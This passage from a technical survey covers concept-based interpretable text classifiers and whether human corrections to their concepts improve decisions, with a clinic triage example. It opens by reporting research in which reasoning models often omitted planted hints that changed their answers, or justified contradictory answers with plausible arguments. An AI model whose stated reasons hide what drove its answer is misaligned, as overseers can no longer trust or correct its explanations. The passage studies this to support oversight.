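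A general language model that states its reasons seems to offer both accuracy and a readable explanation, and it needs no concept list and little or no training data. However, no fixed weight determines how much a person's correction to those reasons affects the answer. Suppose the model writes "no chest symptoms reported", and a nurse changes this to "reports chest pain" and asks for a new answer. The model bases that answer on its whole input, which still includes the original message as well as her edit. When Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the final answer usually changed on some tasks and hardly ever changed on others.

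The stated reasons may also leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The problem looks smaller without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for contradictory answers that the models justified with plausible arguments. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

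Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates may differ. Even with a very low rate, the nurse could not be certain how an edit would change the score, as she can with the weighted sum. A developer can keep that certainty and still benefit from a language model's reading ability by using the model only to detect concepts.

### Lists written by experts

Experts can write the list of concepts before anyone trains a model. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* for a classifier that detects online hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate speech). They collected adjectives from the research literature, then extended and refined the list with social scientists. A language model scores how well each adjective describes a post, and a small network turns the scores into a label. Because language models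 can answer the same prompt differently each time, the team computes the scores so that the same text always gets the same result. A clinic would need this too, because otherwise a score could change between a nurse's first and second look at the same text.

The classifier reached an average macro-F1 of 0.69 across five datasets. Macro-F1 scores each class on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages those scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The classifier beat the most recently published figures on four of the five datasets.

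An expert list gives the staff concepts they already use, but no labels. Labelling 2,000 training messages for 30 concepts takes 60,000 judgments. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, Tan describes a compromise in which ChatGPT adds concepts to a human-labelled set and supplies rough labels, and the training method is designed to tolerate labelling errors.

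### Concepts proposed by a language model

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, let GPT-4 write the list and do the labelling. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and adds them in up to 30 rounds:

1. The program finds training texts that the current concepts describe alike but that the classifier gets wrong. Two restaurant reviews may both praise the food and the atmosphere, although one gives three stars and the other five.
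2. GPT-4 sees these texts and the existing list, and proposes a concept that could separate them, such as "menu variety".
3. A further prompt repairs ambiguous questions and formatting errors.
4. GPT-4 measures the new concept in the training texts, and the program refits the readout.
5. The concept stays only if it improves the predictions by more than a set threshold.

Each concept comes with a description, a question to ask of the text, the permitted answers and a guide to when each applies. GPT-4 answers the question and quotes the passage that supports its answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. A linear or logistic regression then adds up the values for all the concepts.

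This format suits human correction unusually well. Two nurses can use the guide to decide what counts as chest pain and the quoted passage to find where to look. Unlike the usual design, the format has a separate value for missing information, although the readout counts it as 0, the same as "uncertain".

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of language-model calls for each new text grows with the number of concepts, and they used only 250 training and 250 test examples for most datasets. *ClinStructor* (2025), which describes a system for structuring clinical notes, criticises the repeated rounds as too computationally demanding for complex tasks and extracts all features in a single step instead. This takes less computation but omits the search for texts that the existing concepts cannot tell apart.

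CB-LLM, the classifier of Sun and colleagues, avoids most of these calls. ChatGPT receives one request per class and lists concepts typical of that class. A sentence embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then encodes every concept and every training text. The score of concept $c_j$ in text $x$ is the product of the two encodings,

$$S_j(x) = E(c_j)\cdot E(x),$$

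and is high when the two are similar in meaning. After setting the scores for other classes' concepts to zero, the questionable step described earlier, the program trains the detector to reproduce them. It then fits a weighted sum in which most weights are close or equal to zero. Scoring the largest datasets, with 560,000 texts each, took about 1.6 hours. The question-by-question method would have needed some 267 million calls for one of them.

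Relying on similarity is risky in a clinic, however, because a text can mention a symptom that the patient doesn't have. "I have no chest pain" would probably score fairly high on the concept of chest pain. CB-LLM also sets negative detector outputs to zero, because it is unclear whether they mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite holds. Paid raters judged how well the highest-scoring texts for a concept matched its name, and gave CB-LLM an average of 4.1 out of 5, against 2.8 for a classifier modeled on the earlier methods. Because they saw only those texts, the ratings don't show how often the detector misses a concept.

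A clinic with only a handful of labelled messages could consider the method in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026), which predicts directly from the similarity between a text and the concepts, without training a detector. This method would presumably have the same trouble with negation.

### Concepts discovered inside a model

Other methods let the network learn its own concepts and look for names afterwards. *Gated Concept Adapters* attaches small modules to several layers of a language model such as RoBERTa. For each word or word fragment, a module turns the layer's internal state into a short list of concept values, and learned gates weaken those that seem irrelevant there. Each module then combines these values into one summary of the document for its layer. For each label, the readout assigns an attention weight to each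 layer, combines the summaries using those weights, and computes a weighted sum of the resulting values. Training penalizes the network for using many concepts at once or using concepts that duplicate each other.

The concepts are named only after this step. A program collects the phrases and documents that activate each concept most strongly, two language models propose names, and a third decides between them. The classifier does not use the names to make predictions, so a wrong name would not affect accuracy, but it would mislead anyone trying to make a correction.

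To check that the readout uses the concepts, the researchers set the ten concepts that most supported a label to zero. On GoEmotions, a dataset of short online comments with 28 emotion labels, this lowered the label's probability by 28 percentage points on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.1 points. But a version trained without the concept penalties showed a larger drop of 37 points. The test shows that the readout depends on certain numbers, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot show whether those numbers represent the concepts they are named after.

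Such a concept is also awkward to correct. Its value can be positive or negative, and a negative value with a negative weight supports the label. Setting the value to zero removes the concept's influence, but there is no obvious number to enter for "present". Similar evidence may also appear at several layers.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a classifier trained to learn concepts that a language model can summarise. It learns 20 concepts, which compete for the words of a document. During training, GPT-4o tries to summarise each concept from ten examples, and a smaller model uses the summary to highlight matching words in new texts. The more these highlights differ from the words the classifier itself used, the larger the penalty. Even so, only 60 to 85 percent of the concepts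 had an identifiable meaning, depending on the dataset, which leaves three to eight of the 20 that nobody could sensibly correct.

Discovered concepts therefore make a poor first list for a nurse or a court clerk. They are more useful to the developer, who can look through them for evidence the experts forgot and then write a proper definition for it.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The table compares each classifier with an unrestricted model that the same researchers tested on the same data. The figures are accuracy percentages, except for the two marked F1.

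| Classifier | Dataset | With concepts | Unrestricted model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model, Ludan and colleagues (2023) | Amazon reviews | 97.2 | 96.4 (GPT-3.5) | +0.8 |
| | AG News topics | 86.0 | 90.4 (GPT-3.5) | −4.4 |
| | Patent categories | 46.4 | 60.4 (GPT-3.5) | −14.0 |
| | Fake news | 75.5 | 95.0 (GPT-3.5) | −19.5 |
| CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues (2024) | Yelp reviews | 98.1 | 97.8 (RoBERTa) | +0.3 |
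| | AG News topics | 94.5 | 95.1 (RoBERTa) | −0.6 |
| ECO-Concept, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Restaurant reviews | 69.7 | 68.2 (RoBERTa) | +1.5 |
| | AG News topics | 94.1 | 94.1 (RoBERTa) | 0.0 |
| *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) | AG News topics | 94.4 | 94.8 (RoBERTa) | −0.4 |
| | Toxic comments, F1 | 70.8 | 71.6 (ModernBERT) | −0.8 |
| | GoEmotions, macro-F1 | 45.9 | 52.3 (RoBERTa) | −6.4 |

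Using concepts loses almost no accuracy on reviews. A review's rating is roughly the sum of separate opinions about food, service and price, so a weighted sum can express it well. Ludan and colleagues suggest that fake news is harder because one concept can depend on another. For example, whether a claim is factual may depend on when somebody made it. With only 250 test texts, one percentage point is two or three texts, so their small differences mean little, but gaps of 14 and 19.5 points are too large to put down to chance.

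GPT-4 measured the concepts in 2023, and a current language model would probably measure some of them better. That would not remove the limits of the concept list or the weighted sum. The size of a model's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. The Text Bottleneck Model beat an ordinary DeBERTa classifier by 35 points at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task close in difficulty to classifying the patents, because DeBERTa had only 250 examples to learn from.

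The GoEmotions result is the most worrying for a clinic because the loss was concentrated on rare emotions, and urgent messages are rare in an ordinary inbox. The researchers recovered most of the loss by training RoBERTa on the emotion labels, then freezing it and fitting the concepts on top, which raised the score to 50.9. But the frozen network's internal states are already organised around the labels, so a good score may partly reflect leakage, where the concept values carry hidden information about the label.

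### What makes a concept checkable

A reviewer can check a concept if she can confirm or reject it from the text in the time she has, and would usually reach the same answer as a colleague. A classifier's accuracy does not show whether its concepts meet this standard. In one study, three authors inspected the concepts that GPT-4 had proposed for six datasets. They found that 25 percent repeated another concept, 15 percent more or less restated the label, 9 percent were harder to judge than the label itself, 6 percent were subjective and only 1 percent were irrelevant. GPT-4 was better at finding concepts that predict the label than concepts worth a reviewer's attention.

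Concepts that repeat each other lengthen the list and also weaken corrections. In the clinic example, "reports chest pain" had a weight of 2.0. Suppose the list also contains "mentions discomfort in the chest", and training splits the weight into 1.2 for the first concept and 0.8 for the second. The detector gives both a probability of 0.1. If the nurse corrects only the first, to 1, the score rises by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, from −1.6 to −0.52. The probability of urgency is then 0.37, so the message stays in the routine queue even though her correction was right. A developer should merge concepts that nearly always occur together before fitting the readout, or have the interface change them together.

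Agreement between readers needs a measure that allows for chance, because most concepts are absent from most documents. Suppose two nurses label 200 messages, and each finds chest pain in ten, but only five of those are the same messages. They agree on 190 of 200, or 95 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if they had marked the same numbers of messages at random:

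$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The definition scored 0.47, so it needs revising before anyone trains a detector on it.

The same kind of test can reveal vague concepts. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of paid annotators and found that they matched 82 percent of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57 percent for fake news. One of the troublesome concepts was "fact checking", for which GPT-4 claimed it could check a text without any outside source. A reviewer who had only the article could not correct that answer either. A legal team would have the same problem with "the witness is credible", and might do better with "the witness contradicts her earlier statement" if that statement is in the file.

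### Values and readouts that respond to corrections

Yes-or-no values are easier to correct than probabilities, because the nurse's entry is then the same kind of value as the detector's output. They are also somewhat less accurate. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on photographs of birds and animals. Yes-or-no values gave 70.8 percent correct on birds and 90.1 percent on animals, while ordinary concept scores gave 75.2 and 92.3 percent. Part of the scores' advantage is legitimate, since a concept detected with 55 percent probability should count less than one detected with 99 percent, and part may again be leakage. A clinic could show the nurse a yes or no and mark uncertain entries, but the readout should then use the values displayed, so that she is not correcting numbers she cannot see.

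The same researchers replaced the weighted sum with a language model. Their system gives Llama 3 the names of the detected concepts, a few candidate labels from the ordinary readout, and some worked examples. A user can then type a correction or add a concept that was not on the list. In one example, a user mentioned a forward-curving feather on the head, and the system correctly changed its answer from rhinoceros auklet to crested auklet. Accuracy on the birds rose from 75.2 to 81.5 percent, close to the 82.5 percent of an unrestricted network.

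A nurse who notices a symptom that the designers forgot benefits from being able to add it as a concept. But the effect of her edit depends on how a language model weighs it, which was also the objection to stated reasons. The evidence also comes only from images. For urgent messages, overriding the label directly is a more reliable way to handle the forgotten symptom.

If a plain weighted sum is too crude, the developer can add a few products of concepts instead of a whole network. Chest pain that began today may be more alarming than the two facts separately suggest. With an extra term $w_{13}\,q_1 q_3$, where $q_1$ stands for chest pain and $q_3$ for symptoms that began today, correcting chest pain to $c_1$ changes the score by

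$$(w_1 + w_{13}\,q_3)(c_1 - q_1).$$

The correction now counts for more when the symptoms are new, and the nurse can still see by how much. Ludan and colleagues note that a decision tree would also work as a readout, and a tree has the benefit of suggesting which concept to check first.

### Missing concepts and inherited shortcuts

If the list lacks a concept that matters, no correction can make up for it. Documents with the same concept values get the same label, whatever else they contain. Even with every yes-or-no value correct, the accuracy of any readout is therefore at most

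$$A_{\max} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible combinations of concept values and $y$ over the labels. Suppose 100 messages request a refill and show none of the other three concepts in the clinic example. Ninety-six are routine, but four patients also mention that they fainted. The most accurate readout calls all 100 routine and misses the four, however carefully the nurse checks the entries.

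The developer can look for such cases by collecting documents that have the same human-verified concept values but different labels, much as the Text Bottleneck Model does in its first step. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) automate the search with a method that keeps adding important and identifiable concepts and labels them with a small language model, so it needs neither human labels nor a large model. But each added concept gives the reviewer one more entry to read, so a symptom that appears in one message in ten thousand may be better handled with the override button.

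Giving the readout some of the language model's internal state as well can help fill the gaps, but it opens the side channel described earlier and so reduces the nurse's control. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues combined their adjectives with such a representation, performance rose by 1.8 percent on average.

Even a complete list can cause errors if its concepts capture a shortcut in the data. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 proposed "hypothesis truthfulness", which considers only the second sentence. Researchers already knew that people who write such test sentences leave clues in them, so a classifier can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The concept's readable name exposed the shortcut, which would have been hidden in an opaque model. Correcting the concept's value in a single case would not help, because the concept should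 not affect the decision at all. The developer has to remove it from the list and refit the readout.

Sun and colleagues demonstrate such a removal by deleting "overpriced" from their classifier of Yelp reviews because people differ about what is expensive. The deletion changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in only 79 percent of them. In some of the others, something other than price may have activated the concept, although the checking model could also have been wrong.

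Shortcuts are hardest to notice when they come from the model that labelled the training data. If a language model marks "reports chest pain" in every message that mentions a cardiologist, a detector trained on its labels will learn to do the same. The concept's name will still look sensible, and the detector will appear highly accurate if the developer tests it against more labels from the same language model. To find the mistake, nurses have to label a sample of messages without first seeing the model's answers, and the sample has to include messages that mention a cardiologist but don't report chest pain.

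## Testing whether corrections improve the decision

A nurse's corrections may not help even when the list of concepts is clear and the detector is accurate. Two classifiers that are equally accurate without any edits can respond very differently to the same edit, so the developer has to test corrections separately.

### The correction curve

Researchers usually test corrections by plotting accuracy or error against the number of concepts corrected. To draw this correction curve, they take cases that were not used to train the classifier and whose true concept values and labels are known. They replace one predicted value in each case with the true one, recompute the labels and measure the accuracy. They then replace a second value, and so on until all the values are true. Because no reviewer takes part, the curve shows what a reviewer who never made a mistake would achieve.

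Koh and colleagues provided the first evidence of this kind for the modern design. The drop in X-ray error mentioned earlier, from above 0.4 to about 0.3 after two corrections, comes from such a curve. They corrected the concepts in the same order for every patient, and chose that order using separate data. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues add that only careful studies with people could establish this.

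On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, because a person who looks at a wing can report its colour in one answer. Accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several such groups. They chose the groups in random order, and many of the questions were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture. They call even these results optimistic, because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

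A curve is easier to compare with others as a single number. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use two. One is the average accuracy over all the steps, which rewards a classifier that improves early. The other is the average change per step,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - A_{i-1}) = \frac{A_n - A_0}{n},$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy after corrections to $i$ groups of concepts. The intermediate values cancel, so a curve that falls for half its length and then recovers gets the same score as one that rises steadily. A clinic whose nurses correct one or two entries per message needs the first few points of the curve, and this second number ignores them.

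The horizontal axis counts entries checked rather than errors corrected, because the simulation replaces values whether or not they were wrong. This makes it useful for planning. If a nurse needs ten seconds to check an entry against the message, the accuracy plotted at three corrections is the accuracy after half a minute.

But a rising accuracy curve can conceal corrections that make individual decisions worse. Suppose that one correction per message moves ten messages out of a hundred into the right queue and four into the wrong one. Accuracy rises by six points, but the curve doesn't show that four patients' messages were misrouted because someone entered a correct value.

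### Leakage

Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept values can make a model's predictions worse. In joint training on the X-rays, they had given the concept error a weight of 1. When they used a weight of 0.01 instead, training did little to make the concept values accurate, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error in the arthritis grade.

A likely explanation is leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the label beyond what their names state. Suppose the clinic's list does not include fainting. During joint training, the detector may learn to give "reports chest pain" a high value in messages about fainting, because this produces the right label. A patient then writes that she fainted this morning and does not mention pain. The detector gives chest pain 0.9, breathlessness 0.1, symptoms that began today 0.9 and a refill request 0.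 With the weights from the earlier example, the score is 1.05 and the probability of urgency is 0.74. The nurse sees that the patient reports no chest pain and correctly sets the entry to 0, but this removes the only sign of the fainting from the concept values. The score falls by 1.8, the probability drops to 0.32, and the message goes to the routine queue.

Leakage can also occur through the exact score the detector gives a concept. If the detector tends to give 0.95 to chest pain that turns out to be urgent and 0.55 to chest pain that sounds like a pulled muscle, the interface may show "present" both times. A nurse who confirms the entry replaces either score with 1, which removes the difference between them.

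*Measuring What Matters* tests whether corrections improve a classifier's decisions by setting every concept to its true label and measuring the change in accuracy. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The robots are generated for the test, so every true concept and the rule behind the labels are known. When a concept-based classifier used the concepts from that rule, correcting all of them raised its accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 percent. On three other concept sets, which relied on automated tools to choose or label the concepts, correcting every concept lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

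To find out why, they replaced each predicted value with the classifier's own yes-or-no answer, 1 if the value was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This corrects no errors, yet accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the true labels, so most of the drop came from losing the decimals. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, so a small drop does not prove leakage. Comparing the true labels with the rounded answers is more informative. On the good concept sets, the true labels helped more, as expected.

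Leakage can appear as a dip in a correction curve. Galliamov and colleagues found pronounced dips in the middle of the curves for jointly trained models with decimal values, which they attribute to leaky concept values. Models restricted to yes-or-no values eventually did well but improved slowly over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy reviewer makes. To reduce leakage, the researchers add a training penalty on the information that concept values carry about the input, balanced against how well those values predict the label. The penalty reduced two standard measures of leakage on the bird photographs, and the curves then rose steadily.

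### Partial corrections

A true correction can also make the prediction worse without any leakage. Suppose the patient with pressure behind her breastbone also wrote that she gets out of breath on the stairs, so that all four concepts in the clinic example are present. The table shows the results when the nurse corrects different entries to 1. The last column gives the prediction loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label, here "urgent". A lower loss is better.

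| Entries corrected | Score | Probability of urgency | Queue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 0.17 | Routine | 1.78 |
| Refill request | −1.9 | 0.13 | Routine | 2.04 |
| Chest pain | 0.2 | 0.55 | Urgent | 0.60 |
| Chest pain and refill request | −0.1 | 0.475 | Routine | 0.74 |
| All four | 1.2 | 0.77 | Urgent | 0.26 |

The detector had underestimated both the chest pain and the refill request. Those errors push the score in opposite directions, so fixing only the second one makes the prediction worse. If a nurse corrects only the chest pain, the message moves into the urgent queue, but if she then confirms the refill request, it moves back out. Only someone who checks all 30 concepts gets the full benefit, and few people will do that when other messages are waiting.

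Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, gave this problem a formal definition. Let $R_S$ be the average loss over all cases after a person sets the concepts in a set $S$ to their true values, and $R_\varnothing$ the average loss with no corrections. The harm of correcting $S$ is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing .$$

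Correcting $S$ is harmful if this number is above zero. They call the harm partial harm when $S$ leaves out some concepts and endpoint harm when it includes them all. Because the definition averages over cases, a correction can count as safe even though it hurts some people. In the clinic, where most messages that ask for tablets are routine, correcting refill requests may well lower the average loss and still raise the loss for the patient with the chest complaint.

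Their theoretical result concerns classifiers with a side channel, here a set of unlabelled numbers called a residual. Earlier work had argued that leakage is harmless in such a classifier if, first, the residual contains everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts and, second, information about each concept sits in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that even if the second condition holds exactly, with an arbitrarily small violation of the first, true corrections can raise the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount.

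The construction works because the correction changes the concept but not the residual. The readout learned to use the predicted concept and the residual together, and the correction can create a combination that it handles badly. This proves that severe harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is. If a developer leaves out the side channel, the theorem no longer applies, but corrections can still cause harm in a similar way. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one of two related concepts can also create an unusual combination, and a partial correction harmed the clinic's classifier, which has no side channel.

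### Training a classifier to avoid harm

One remedy is to train the readout on corrected values. Verghese and colleagues first tried an endpoint loss, which measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. On bird photographs with 50 concepts, correcting all the concepts then no longer did harm on average. But in 91 percent of 512 random correction orders, the average loss still rose above its uncorrected level before all the concepts had been corrected.

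They therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises each step that makes a prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\right]_+ .$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one training example after the concepts in $S$ are corrected, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The brackets with the plus sign keep any increase in the loss and replace any decrease with zero. During training, the program samples $S$ and $i$ at random. It prevents this penalty from directly changing the concept predictions, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting them.

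The share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51 percent, and the largest harm in each model, averaged across models, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy on the species barely changed. The original harm was small, though, because a rise of 0.0054 in the average loss corresponds to a relative drop of about half a percent in the typical probability of the right species, and orders with much smaller rises also count as harmful. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. This is a concern for text, where no list covers everything a patient might mention.

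### Harm and useful gain

Less harm does not have to mean better corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the two by looking at each correction event, meaning one case together with the set of concepts that a person corrects in it. Some events raise the loss and others lower it. The average rise over all events is the harm $\mathcal{H}$, and the average fall is the useful gain $\mathcal{G}$, so that

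$$\text{corrected loss} = \text{starting loss} + \mathcal{H} - \mathcal{G}.$$

Harm alone can be misleading, because a classifier that ignored corrections would have none. In the clinic example, there are four events in which the nurse corrects a single entry of the patient's message. Correcting the refill request raises the loss, and the other three corrections lower it. Over the four events, the harm is 0.064, the useful gain is 0.535, and the average loss falls from 1.78 to 1.31. If a developer halved the effect of every correction, the harm would fall to 0.032, but the useful gain would fall to 0.298 and the average loss after correction would be 1.52 instead of 1.31.

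Harm can also fall because the classifier starts from worse predictions. If a correction raises one version's loss from 0.50 to 0.60, the harm is 0.10. If it raises another version's loss from 0.58 to 0.62, the harm is only 0.04, although the second version's predictions are worse both before and after the correction.

Lai and colleagues looked for these effects in breast ultrasound, where radiologists describe a lump by features such as its shape, margin and orientation, and the label is benign or malignant. They compared two ways of training on corrected values. Mean-case training minimises the average loss over the possible sets of corrections to an image, and worst-case training minimises the largest loss. They gave both models the same starting predictions so that only the responses to corrections could differ, then applied all 62 possible partial corrections of the six features to each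 image.

Worst-case training lowered harm in all 21 comparisons, across seven combinations of training data and three image collections, but it lowered useful gain by more each time, so the corrected predictions were worse. For models trained and tested on the largest collection, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers corrected two features per image and chose between models by their harm. The model with less harm fixed fewer wrong predictions, with a difference of between 0.7 and 3.4 percent of all cases.

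The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent studies would be. The concept detectors were also poor. On the largest collection, they were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. Among cases where the detector got more than two thirds of the features right, Lai and colleagues found no clear difference in the corrected loss. A separate test on 146 reserved cases found an effect in the same direction as the main result, but it could have been due to chance. The study shows convincingly that harm can fall while corrections become less helpful, but not how often this happens with a good detector.

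The same researchers retested the monotonic loss on the birds. It again lowered the largest harm in all 80 concept sets. It also raised the loss in all 80, both before and after correction, and almost all of the increase was present before any correction. They then fixed the starting predictions so that the penalty could affect only the response to corrections. The model kept 8.5 percent of the harm from a first correction and 9.3 percent of the useful gain, so the penalty had mostly taught it to respond less to corrections.

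This may be because the monotonic loss penalises every rise on a single example, including rises caused by corrections that help on average. In the clinic, it would penalise the negative weight on refill requests because of the patient with chest pain, although that weight sorts most messages correctly. Before the penalty had any influence, such steps would have accounted for 40 percent of it. Weaker versions caused fewer problems. At a hundredth of the original strength, the penalty achieved 10 percent of the harm reduction without raising the loss after partial correction. A developer who wants to use it should start at that strength and monitor the useful gain.

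### Corrections that are wrong

All these results assume that the person enters the correct concept values. In its robot experiments, *Measuring What Matters* also simulates an expert who gets each concept right 80 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the ordinary concept-based classifier when it uses the right concepts. The concepts most likely to change the label were corrected first.

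| Source of the corrections | None | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Simulated expert, 80 percent accurate | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model, about 80 percent accurate | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

When the fallible expert makes the corrections, the first helps most and later ones undo part of the benefit, whereas extra corrections that use true values do no damage. A clinic with hurried nurses might therefore do better by limiting them to one correction than by letting them edit everything.

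The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall but much less useful. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that the detector could not recognise and that needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers on that concept alone, the benefits of their corrections were also swapped. To predict whether nurses' corrections will help, the developer therefore needs to know their accuracy on the entries that the detector gets wrong, not just their average accuracy.

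A short calculation shows how accurate they need to be. Suppose a share $a$ of a nurse's changes is right and lowers the loss by $g$ on average, while the rest are wrong and raise it by $h$. Her changes help on average only if $a\,g > (1-a)\,h$, that is, if

$$a > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If a wrong change does three times as much harm as a right one does good, more than 75 percent of a reviewer's changes must be right for them to help overall. When reviewers are less accurate than this, the system may need a rule about whose answer to use, which the next section covers.

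### From images to text

The correction experiments described here used images, except for some by Verghese and colleagues that used synthetic numbers. The arithmetic in these experiments also applies to text, but the effects may differ in size. A patient's message leaves most symptoms unmentioned, whereas a photograph of a bird shows most of its attributes. A language model that returns only ones and zeros cannot leak information through decimals, but it can still mark chest pain as present in a message that mentions only fainting. The failed attempt to steer a clinical language model, described in the section on medical text, is another reason not to assume that these results carry over.

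Researchers would have to repeat at least three analyses on messages or case files whose concepts people have labelled: the check with the classifier's own rounded answers, the curves for one to three corrections, and the separate count of harm and gain. Such data are scarce. *Measuring What Matters* lists the ten datasets used most for concept-based models, and only one consists of text, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts. Correcting a classifier's reading of a reviewer's opinion of the food has no obvious practical purpose. The robot generator can also produce written descriptions, which would be an inexpensive way to test the software first, but that test would not show the difficulties a nurse has with a rambling message.

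### A release test

A developer can turn these findings into a test that the classifier must pass before anyone relies on corrections. The example here is the clinic's classifier, but the steps would be the same for court files.

1. **Label a test set by hand.** Two nurses label the concepts in messages that played no part in training, without seeing the classifier's output, and a senior colleague settles disagreements. Lai and colleagues obtained their ultrasound labels this way. The set needs many urgent messages. If true corrections wrongly remove none of 300 urgent messages from the urgent queue, the real rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If one message in fifty is urgent, finding 300 of them takes about 15,000 messages.

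2. **Fix the correction events in advance.** Every version of the classifier gets the same messages with the same corrections. The events should match what nurses have time for. With 30 concepts and a budget of two corrections, there are 30 single corrections and 435 pairs per message, which a computer can work through in moments. They should include entries that were already right, because confirming a value of 0.8 as 1 also changes the score.

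3. **Report the starting loss, harm and useful gain separately.** The developer should add how many messages the corrections move into the right queue and how many into the wrong one, with urgent and routine messages counted apart. The loss treats a delayed heart attack and a needlessly hurried refill as errors of the same kind, and a clinic does not. To choose between versions, each should start from its own predictions, since that is how the clinic will use it.

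4. **Repeat the events with wrong corrections.** The disagreements between the two nurses give a rough error rate for each concept, and a trial with a realistic time limit gives a better one. The test should apply these rates concept by concept, instead of one average rate for all.

5. **Check for leakage.** The developer replaces the predicted values with the classifier's own rounded answers. If accuracy falls by nearly as much as it does with true values, the readout depends on something that the concept names do not describe.

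6. **Compare the result with the alternatives.** On the robots, an opaque network reached 88 percent. The concept-based classifier beat it after corrections when it had the right concepts, but remained about two points behind when the list lacked some foot shapes, even with every entry corrected. A clinic should also measure how well nurses do if they spend the same seconds reading the message and choosing the queue themselves.

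The developer should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results. One reasonable rule is that corrections within the budget, made at the nurses' real error rates, must lower the average loss and leave the classifier more accurate than the opaque one. The rule would also require that the number of urgent messages moved to the routine queue by corrections stay under a limit set by the clinic.

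The test has to be repeated after every change to the concepts, the detector or the weights, even if the change looks harmless. For example, a clinician who thinks that asking for tablets should never count against urgency might have that weight set to zero. The researchers made a similar change on the robots when they prevented the weight for knees from being negative. Accuracy before corrections rose, but the benefit of correcting every concept fell from about eight points to one or two.

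## Deciding what to check first when time is short

A nurse with ten seconds for a message cannot check 30 concepts, and may not get through four. The interface therefore has to show her some entries first, and she needs to know when she can stop. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the order matters. To halve the classifier's error on the bird photographs, the researchers had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts when they picked concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the detector was least sure about.

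Suppose checking concept $j$ takes $t_j$ seconds and the nurse has $B$ seconds for the case. She wants to check the set of concepts that makes the label most likely to be right, with a total checking time of at most $B$. Thirty concepts have about a billion possible sets, and the benefit of each set depends on true values that are unknown until she checks. Practical methods therefore score each concept and start with the highest. Some recompute the scores after every answer.

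### Rules for ranking the concepts

Shin and colleagues compared a random order with five ways of scoring concepts:

- **Uncertainty** puts the concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5 first.
- **Contribution** multiplies each concept's value by the effect that a small change in it has on the output. For a weighted sum, this ranks concepts by the size of $w_j q_j$.
- **Expected change** tries both possible values of a concept, measures how far the label probabilities would move each time, and averages the two results using the detector's probability.
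- **Expected decrease in uncertainty** tries both values in the same way but measures how much more certain the label would become.
- **Actual error** puts the concepts with the largest mistakes first. It requires the true values, so it serves only as a benchmark.

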